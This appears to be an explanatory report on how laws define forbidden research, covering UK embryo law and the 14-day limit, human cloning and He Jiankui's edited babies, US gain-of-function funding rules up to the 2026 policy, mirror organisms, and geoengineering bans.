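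### From a forbidden list to a permitted one

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced the 2001 Act from October 2009. It now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing any process capable of producing one. Nobody may place an embryo in a woman unless it is a "permitted embryo". A permitted embryo must come from an egg from a woman's ovaries and a sperm from a man's testes, and must have unaltered DNA and no added cells.

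Under the 2008 Act, a new technique is forbidden until Parliament or ministers allow it. This avoids the problem with the 1990 ban, which described one technique and so did not cover a different one that scientists invented later. The 2008 Act's clause on altered DNA made gene-edited babies illegal in Britain four years before researchers showed that CRISPR, now the standard tool for editing genes, could cut DNA at a chosen place.

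The drawback is that the Act also forbids techniques that people may later want. The 2008 Act let ministers make an exception for one, which prevents mothers from passing on mitochondrial disease. In the version used in Newcastle, doctors move the parents' genes from one fertilised egg into another that has healthy mitochondria. This is a form of nuclear transfer, but it doesn't produce a clone. Parliament approved the exception in 2015, and the Newcastle team reported eight births in 2025. Growing eggs and sperm from stem cells could be the next technique people want. The 2008 Act rules out using such eggs and sperm to start a pregnancy. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, reported in June 2026 that some scientists think viable human ones are about seven years away.

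A very wide definition can stop research that nobody meant to ban. New South Wales's *Human Cloning for Reproduction and Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003* defines an embryo as anything that arises from fertilisation or "any other process that initiates organised development" of an entity with a human genome. This wording, which Australia's federal law shares, would have prevented the British problem of 2001. In recent years, however, scientists have learned to grow clusters of stem cells that imitate an early embryo. Australian regulators decided that some of these models were embryos, and the Nuffield Council finds that this reading has effectively halted the work there. In Britain the models fall outside the law, and scientists follow a voluntary code published in 2024. The council wants Parliament to declare that models are not embryos but to forbid implanting one in a person or an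 animal.

### The 14-day limit

The 1990 Act also limits how long scientists may keep any human embryo. They must stop after 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears if that is sooner. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. After it appears, an embryo rarely splits into twins, so some philosophers treat that stage as the beginning of an individual. The 14-day limit came from a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Warnock admitted that the limit could have been a different number, but defended having a fixed one on practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

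Even the simple 14-day limit on embryo research depended on a definition. The 1990 Act counted from the day when "the gametes are mixed", but nuclear transfer does not involve mixing gametes, so the limit had no clear starting point for a cloned embryo. The 2008 Act counts from the day on which "the process of creating the embryo began".

For more than 30 years the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Pressure to extend the limit followed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments in 2021, and in 2024 the HFEA proposed a limit of 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage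 and congenital disorders.

In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* described the 14-day limit as in force and under review. A minister had told the Lords in July that the government was still considering changes to the Act, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*. Most other countries that permit embryo research have the same limit. Scientists appear to have complied well, but until 2016 complying took almost no effort, so that record is poor evidence of whether they would obey the limit if they had a strong reason to cross it.

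### Why is there no cloned child?

Nobody has shown that a cloned human being exists. The best-known claim came from Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity. In December 2002 Clonaid's director, Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A journalist arranged for independent scientists to test the DNA of mother and child, but the company never gave them access. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos claimed, also without confirmation, to have put 11 cloned embryos into four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy.

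Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but there are no confirmed clones in countries without a ban either. The bans may not be the reason, since there are other good explanations.

Cloning primates hardly works. In January 2018 Qiang Sun, Mu-ming Poo and colleagues in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Using cells from a fetus, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Using cells from an adult, they put 181 embryos into 42 surrogates and got two infants that soon died. Someone hoping to copy a living person would be in a similar position to the scientists using adult cells. They would have to recruit dozens of women, most of whom would not become pregnant or would miscarry, and might still have no surviving child. In 2024 the Shanghai scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than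 two years, but they had needed to give the embryo a placenta-forming layer from an ordinary fertilised one.

Demand for human cloning also seems low. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of a dead relative would be a new person with the same genes, born decades later. There is some demand for copies, since pet owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, but human cloning would require finding women willing to go through the failed pregnancies.

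Research cloning might have perfected the early steps of reproductive cloning for others to use, and it made some progress. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov and colleagues in Oregon became the first to grow stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then most laboratories had lost interest. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka had shown that adding four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell, and the method worked in human cells a year later. It needs no eggs and destroys no embryos. Research cloning, which was permitted but close to the forbidden aim, shrank because of this better method, which the drafters of the bans could not have arranged.

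Finally, professional disapproval deters attempts at human cloning. A fertility specialist who announced one would lose colleagues, access to journals and probably a medical licence. This disapproval is hard to separate from the law, because each supports the other.

Before about 2013 the bans probably made little difference, because nobody could have produced a cloned baby. They may matter more now that the first steps work in humans and the whole procedure works in monkeys, though poorly. Only a competent clinic could attempt it, and that clinic would risk losing its licence.

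### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that any child will pass the change on, carried much the same stigma as human cloning, and many countries had rules against it. But it was far easier to do, and somebody did it within about six years of the invention of CRISPR.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He injected CRISPR into their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that many strains of the virus need to enter cells. The children did not need this protection, because washing the sperm already prevents infection from the father. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018 and another to a third child in 2019. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and the twins may have had a mixture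 of edited and unedited cells.

Chinese health ministry standards from 2003 barred clinics from manipulating the genes of human embryos for reproduction, and guidelines from the same year barred scientists from implanting embryos used in research. But these were administrative rules with weak penalties, and no criminal statute mentioned gene editing. Investigators later found that He Jiankui's team had forged an ethics approval and sent other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because the fathers had HIV and clinics would have turned them away.

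No inspector detected He Jiankui's experiment. To a clinic, the transfer of an edited embryo looks like any other IVF treatment. Several foreign scientists knew or suspected what He was planning, and none stopped it. The experiment became public on 25 November 2018 because He wanted recognition. His team had listed it in a public register of clinical trials, where a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found it, and He released videos about the twins within hours. A scientist who wanted only the babies could have kept quiet, so the absence of other known cases is weaker evidence than it seems that there have been no others.

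In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, and gave two colleagues lesser sentences. The charge was practising medicine without a licence, because no offence fitted better.

China then amended its criminal law. Since March 2021, it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Like the British Parliament in 2001, Chinese legislators banned the act of implantation, and they included the animal wombs that had worried Baroness Knight. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines against any clinical research on heritable editing, and since May 2026 hospitals have had to register clinical research on new biomedical techniques with the national health authorities.

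The comparison with embryo editing suggests that technical difficulty prevented much of the human cloning that people credit bans with preventing. He Jiankui needed an IVF clinic, a few willing couples and a cheap reagent to edit embryos, and he went ahead despite the rules and the near-certain disapproval of other scientists. Still, hundreds of laboratories could have done the same by 2018, and only one is known to have tried. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for implantation, but held back after the health ministry called the idea premature.

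Since December 2015, the US Congress has used a provision in the annual spending law to bar the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. This makes a lawful trial of heritable editing impossible but does not restrict privately funded laboratory work. In October 2025, Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether heritable editing can be made safe.

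## What happened when the United States stopped funding gain-of-function research?

The US government has twice stopped paying for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, first from 2014 to 2017 and again since 2025. The first halt covered three kinds of virus and stopped 21 projects, nearly half of which the government later let continue. The second covered every pathogen and stopped about 40 projects, around half of them on tuberculosis, which had rarely come up in the debate before.

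Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, which includes much routine microbiology. The dispute is over the small part that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. Officials have revised their definition of this part several times since 2012.

### Bird flu and the first rules

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it almost never spread between people. Both teams had NIH funding and wanted to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for in birds. Critics feared that an accident or a copycat could start the pandemic the work was supposed to prevent.

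In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The panel changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. Influenza researchers had meanwhile begun their voluntary halt, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In February 2013, a month after the halt ended, the government published two documents setting out new policies, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

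The wording that matters most today goes back to March 2012, when the government issued a policy on dual-use research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It listed seven effects that would bring an experiment under review, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. A companion policy for universities in 2014 covered research that produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be anticipated to produce one of these effects. Like the 2026 policy, it combined tests of result, purpose and risk, and its seven effects were nearly the same. But research that met the definition required only a review and a plan to reduce the risk, and the policy did not apply to scientists whose pathogen was not on the list.

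### The pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers at the National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for work that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause did not apply to studies of natural viruses unless the research was likely to enhance the viruses, and an agency could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

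The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers needed a strain that would infect mice so that they could test treatments. The wording of the pause covered work that made a virus more harmful to mammals, including mice, so it covered theirs even though few people thought it a danger to humans.

Officials also had to decide which projects met the definition. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article from a campaign group, describes one such decision. In 2016 NIH staff asked an internal committee to review experiments on bat coronaviruses that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was supporting in Wuhan. NIH decided that the pause did not apply because it saw no good reason to expect the viruses to become more dangerous to people.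 As a safeguard, it required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which infected mice became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. The viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid-19, but the dispute persuaded many politicians that NIH could not be trusted to classify research it funded.

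### A review that few projects reached

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and the health department began reviewing projects one at a time under a new framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded natural viruses and work to develop vaccines or monitor circulating strains. A department committee considered whether each project's benefits justified the risk.

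By the start of 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. This was partly because a project had to meet several conditions at once to fit the definition. The committee also saw only what the funding agencies sent it, and those agencies had an interest in the science. Researchers may have stopped proposing experiments that were likely to cause trouble. No one can tell from the number alone which of these reasons mattered most, so it is weak evidence that officials let dangerous work through.

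The advisory board proposed a wider definition in 2022. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), it wanted reviews to cover pathogens with low fatality rates, because Covid-19 devastated the world even though it kills a small share of those infected. The board also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

In May 2024, the Biden administration adopted a new policy that replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", because the older term was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The policy required special review for more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new policy gave more weight to risks to crops and animals and applied the strictest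 scrutiny to the revival of extinct pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would tell the public little about the risky projects.

NIH (2025) announced that it would apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it.

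### The 2025 order and the suspended grants

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to end it in countries such as China. It defined the term as research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes. The order kept the seven effects from 2012, with small changes, but dropped the list of 15 agents and the risk test. On its face, it did not cover researchers who foresaw a dangerous outcome but neither sought nor achieved it.

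In practice officials applied the order much more widely than that. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), published on 18 June, told grant holders to search their own projects by 30 June and allowed no exceptions. NIH also asked its infectious disease institute for a list of projects that could "potentially" meet the definition. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the institute's staff removed projects they judged to fall outside the definition. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, considered this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list. Every project on it would stay paused until the new policy settled each case.

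Treatment Action Group (2025), an American organisation that campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, reviewed the suspended grants that July. It counted more than 40, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and noted that Memoli had flagged a further 172 for possible suspension. NIH's reviewers had considered nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. Memoli's critics and NIH therefore agree on the main facts but disagree on whether the staff should have used their judgment.

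Twelve of the tuberculosis grants fell under the outcome concerning resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group explains that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to identify genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system, and that others aimed to weaken it. Studying resistance may well produce a resistant strain in the laboratory, which on a literal reading "achieves" the outcome. The order's other condition, significant consequences for society, should have excluded most of this work, because antibiotics can treat tuberculosis, the disease spreads slowly, and resistant strains are already common in nature. But Memoli had overruled the staff who applied the definition, and left the final decision on each project to the later policy.

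Other suspended projects studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly, according to a report in the journal *Science*, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). By the report's count, 40 projects were still suspended in the summer of 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, and NIH had since paused at least several more.

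In 2025 NIH also cancelled a network of centres that studied emerging infections around the world. The centres tested the blood of people who work with animals for signs of exposure to wild viruses, and a few projects used live viruses to develop drugs and vaccines. None made viruses more dangerous to people, according to Safety News' *Pandemic vaccine research canned*. David Wang, who led one of the centres, called the claim that the work was unsafe "totally unsubstantiated". NIH has since revived the network with a limit on searching for viruses in wildlife. This limit is separate from the gain-of-function rules, which apply to altering dangerous viruses rather than finding them.

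### What does the 2026 text forbid?

The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. They finished it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The table shows how the definition had changed by then.

| Rule | Pathogens covered | Work covered | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Produces, aims to produce or is reasonably anticipated to produce any of seven effects | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
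| Pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Reasonably anticipated to make the virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new funding, with exemptions |
| Framework, 2017 | Likely pandemic pathogens | Reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced one | Case-by-case review of risks and benefits |
| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes | Suspension |
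| Policy, 2026 | Any biological agent | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes | No federal funding |

The 2026 policy restores the risk test that the executive order had dropped. It withholds money from research involving any of seven outcomes if the research also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are making an agent more harmful, defeating immunity or vaccines, creating resistance to treatment or evading detection, increasing stability or spread, changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects, making hosts more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent.

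The U.S. Government describes this as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. A biological agent is now any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a person, animal, plant "or other living organism", spoil food or water, or damage materials or natural resources. Read literally, the definition includes viruses that infect only bacteria, which doctors are testing as a treatment for stubborn infections. Changing the range of bacteria such a virus attacks would be one of the seven outcomes. Only the condition about consequences for society keeps this research out of the ban.

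That condition therefore has to exclude a lot, but the policy defines it loosely. It requires a "substantially negative" effect on an area such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and lost trade in an agricultural commodity. Smaller harms in several areas can add up to a significant one. The harm can also come from information, so an experiment might meet the condition because of what others could do with the published result.

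Research in the milder "potential" category can still get federal money after review. This category has the same condition about consequences as the forbidden one and differs mainly in how likely the outcome has to be. The policy explains that an experiment "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But it doesn't define "substantial risk", the threshold for the forbidden category. Suppose an experiment might make a plant virus spread faster. If specialists put the chance at one in a million, the experiment falls outside both categories. At one in two, it is presumably forbidden. At one in twenty, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the project has to end.

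The policy is also unclear about benefits. According to a footnote to the definition, the benefit of developing medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. This could mean that a valuable enough project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, or only that reviewers should consider benefits when they look at the milder category. Under the 2017 framework, the committee could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if it thought the work was worth the risk. The 2026 reviewers must instead "ensure research does not meet the definition" of the forbidden category.

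### Attestation, review and penalties

Before applying for funding, the lead scientist on any life sciences project must decide whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and put the answer in writing. The university must attest that the answer is correct, and an official it appoints to do so certifies the application. If the work might fall into either category, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the work, the scientist and committee must add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to avoid anything forbidden.

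A single review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. Its members must include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and the government must publish their names. The target for a decision is 90 days "to the extent practicable", or 30 days for emergencies and matters critical to national security. According to 虎嗅网, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer grade their own homework. The new body addresses the main complaint about the 2017 framework, but only for projects that reach it. The funding agencies also set up the body, so it is independent of any one funder but not of the government.

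A scientist who writes that a project is harmless avoids the review. Agencies must look for projects that scientists have misclassified, whether deliberately or carelessly, and the review body may audit up to 25% of these statements each year but need not audit any. If it audited the full 25%, a false statement would have a one in four chance of being picked, and a scientist who made three would have about a 58% chance of having at least one audited. NIH alone has normally made around 10,000 new research grants a year, so checking a quarter of the statements would mean reading thousands of files. An auditor can judge from a file whether the scientist classified the planned work properly, but not whether the laboratory is doing something else.

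The policy also covers unexpected results. If a project begins to look as though it meets the forbidden definition, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. A scientist who does this has followed the policy, which makes the result test workable in cases like the mousepox experiment, where nobody foresaw the outcome. But the government can also punish a "failure to recognize" an unexpected result, so honest scientists who misjudge their own data are at risk.

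Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A researcher's violation may also count against their employer. Large medical schools receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year from NIH, so their administrators have good reason to stop a project early if it might break the rules, whatever its scientific value.

Grant contracts must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. This lets the government use the False Claims Act to recover three times its losses from anyone who lied to get federal money. A whistleblower can bring such a case and keep part of the proceeds, which gives laboratory staff, who see much more than an auditor does, a reason to report violations.

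### What does the policy leave out?

Purely computational work is outside the ban unless it involves a country or institution that the government has listed as a concern. The U.S. Government includes software for designing "novel forms of biological agents" in this exemption. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make one of the designs in a laboratory. Like the treaty on missile defence, it therefore restricts a physical step, though here the design may be the harder part. A White House group will monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence, but the policy doesn't give the group power to stop that work.

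Privately funded research also remains lawful, and some work may move to private funding. The 2025 order required a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any new law it needed. That deadline passed at the start of November 2025. The July 2026 policy still promised only that a working group would explore the options.

The order also called for suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen what customers order, including customers at private laboratories. NIH published guidance in November 2026, but it binds only scientists with federal funding. By 13 July 2027, they must buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers.

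### When does it take effect?

Accounts of the timetable differ for two reasons. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the government released it on 28 July, and some accounts, including Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), count from the later date. The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its section on implementation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days.

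| Step | Counting from 20 July | Counting from 28 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review body (90 days) | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Agency guidance (120 days) | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| University committees and new grant terms (180 days) | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

This is why *Science* expected the review body by 26 October, while CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* expected the policy to take effect in mid-November.

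The ban on funding was official policy by December 2026, but much of what was needed to apply it was apparently not ready. In late November Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and advised researchers to watch for guidance. NIH will keep the flagged projects paused until its guidance and the review body both exist, so the 40 projects appear to have been on hold for about 17 months. When the pause ends, each project must go through the new process before it can restart. A review that began in early December and took the full 90 days would end in March 2027.

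NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar conference. A draft from August 2026 would extend them from recombinant DNA to a broader range of biological hazards, with stricter review for riskier work. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### Critics and the government's reply

Lipsitch, who now works at Stanford, wanted tighter controls but has doubts about these. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objects to the risk test. 虎嗅网 reports her as saying that scientists do experiments because they cannot predict the results, so they will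 often be unable to classify their work in advance.

The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight but argues that stopping some of the listed research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

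The U.S. Government replies that the policy is "not intended to impede" basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products. It describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) adds that the policy is the first explicit prohibition of this kind and that even work with strong safeguards can carry risk. In a separate statement quoted in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, he said that the "overwhelming majority" of biomedical research greatly benefits society and that only extraordinary risks would receive the highest scrutiny.

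The government is right that one policy is simpler than the four it replaces, and right to take the decision away from the agency that wants the research done. But its reply describes what it intends, which doesn't answer Lipsitch's objection that the wording allows very different results. Recent history supports him. Officials who read one definition narrowly sent three projects for review in about five years, while officials who read another broadly suspended 40 in a summer. Gronvall's point about prediction is weaker, since specialists can often tell a likely outcome from a remote one, and every earlier policy since 2012 also relied on such forecasts. But a wrong forecast does more harm under the 2026 policy, because it can lead to a refusal and not just a longer review.

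Nobody can yet say whether the restrictions have made an accident less likely, because serious laboratory accidents are rare and poorly reported. The suspended tuberculosis work was never likely to cause a pandemic.

### Mirror organisms

The 2026 policy also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly.

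In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and published a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project. They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts, but they did not want to stop work on mirror molecules.

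Other scientists doubt the danger is so great. Some think a mirror bacterium would struggle to feed itself, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for it. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in Hangzhou, argues that mirror cells are a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful chemistry. Even people who oppose mirror cells disagree about where research should stop. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could make drugs cheaply, but it would be a large step towards a living mirror cell. No government had passed a law against mirror life by the summer of 2026, and some scientists considered a ban premature, according to 虎嗅网.

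The American restriction consists of one footnote to the first of the seven outcomes, making an agent more harmful. It reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The fit is awkward because building a mirror bacterium would create a new organism rather than enhance an existing one, but under the footnote, creation counts.

For now, only the purpose test has much effect on mirror research, because nobody can make a mirror organism and no current experiment has a substantial risk of producing one by accident. A laboratory that makes mirror proteins as possible drugs can therefore keep its federal money, while one that proposes the same chemistry as a step towards a living mirror cell could lose it.

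## What do limits on weather modification and geoengineering forbid?

Most limits on changing the weather or the climate apply to outdoor releases, not to computer models or laboratory work. American state bans depend on the purpose of the release, so it can be a crime to release a gas from a balloon as an experiment even though a ship may lawfully emit the same gas in its exhaust. So far, local objections and nervous partners have stopped more experiments than these laws have.

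### Cloud seeding, solar geoengineering and ocean fertilisation

Cloud seeding releases particles, usually of silver iodide, into clouds to increase rain or snow or to reduce hail. The effects are local and brief, and western American states have used it for decades. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) reports that nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on it in 2024.

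Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight, but nobody yet does it on a large scale. One version, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this in 1991 and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for about two years. Another, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean.

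Ocean fertilisation is a way of removing carbon dioxide. A ship spreads iron or another nutrient to make plankton grow, in the hope that some of the carbon they absorb will sink.

### The 1977 convention: a ban on hostile use

Between 1967 and 1972 the US military seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. After the operation became public, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted a convention against hostile environmental modification, which opened for signature in 1977. The convention covers any technique for changing the Earth or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

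According to the ICRC (2026), a state breaks the convention only if its use of environmental modification is hostile, harms another member state, and has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. A single afternoon of cloud seeding over one mountain road might therefore be too minor to break the convention.

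The convention doesn't forbid research. An air force may study how to steer a hurricane, provided it never uses one to harm an enemy. Article III also protects peaceful uses. Because the convention forbids only hostile use, a country that cooled its own climate and accidentally dried out a neighbour's farms would not have broken it, though it might have broken other international law.

### The biodiversity decision of 2010

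Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a much broader limit in 2010. According to the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, governments should ensure that no climate-related geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and proper consideration of the risks. The limit exempts small-scale scientific studies in "a controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and assess the environmental impact beforehand.

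This decision is not legally binding, though people often call it a moratorium. A later Convention on Biological Diversity document describes the paragraph as "guidance". According to InforMEA, the parties have noted that very few of them reported what they had done to apply it. The United States has never joined the convention.

The exemption is also hard to apply because the decision does not specify how small a small-scale study must be or whether a controlled setting can be outdoors. If the exemption covers only laboratory work, scientists could not do the field studies that might supply the missing scientific basis. But most proposed outdoor experiments could go ahead if it also covers releasing a few kilograms of material from a balloon.

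### Legitimate research at sea

The London Convention and the newer London Protocol regulate dumping at sea. In 2008 their members agreed that they should not allow ocean fertilisation except for "legitimate scientific research", and in 2010 they adopted a procedure for deciding what qualifies, according to the IMO, the UN shipping agency that administers both treaties. Reviewers consider features that are easier to verify than a researcher's private motives: whether the project would answer a scientific question, whether other scientists have checked the plan, and whether anybody stands to profit directly from the experiment.

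A German and Indian expedition called LOHAFEX tested the new consensus in January 2009. Its ship was already on the way to the Southern Ocean when environmental groups objected and the German government suspended the experiment. The experiment went ahead about two weeks late, after scientific and legal reviews supported it. The iron added to the ocean produced a plankton bloom, but small animals ate much of it and little carbon sank. The research exemption had allowed an experiment whose results supported sceptics of the technique.

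In a less scrupulous project in 2012, a company working with a Haida village in British Columbia spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich material in the Pacific to feed salmon, and hoped to sell carbon credits. Canadian authorities learned of the project and investigated it after the iron was already in the sea.

In 2013 the members of the London Protocol voted to turn the research test into binding law. The amendment defines ocean fertilisation by its "principal intention" of making plankton grow, so it would also cover a company that did this to get more salmon. According to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, the new article forbids countries to allow anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed activity unless that activity is eligible for a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, and only research can get a permit.

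The amendment was still not in force at the end of 2025. Two thirds of the protocol's members must accept it (PortNews, 2013), and only about half a dozen had done so. At their 2025 meeting, the members drew up a plan to increase ratifications, according to a statement from the IMO. Until enough countries ratify, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply, but they are not legally binding.

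### "Express purpose" in Tennessee and Florida

Tennessee passed the first American state ban in 2024. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 709* (2024) forbids anyone to release chemicals, substances or apparatus into the air with the "express purpose" of changing the temperature, the weather or the strength of sunlight. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) imposes a ban in nearly the same words, adding "climate" to the list. Louisiana also passed a ban in 2025.

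A knowing violation in Tennessee is a minor offence, with a fine of up to $10,000 a day and a possible civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. In Florida it is a felony, with up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Florida also repealed its weather-modification licensing system and no longer requires its environment department to study the subject.

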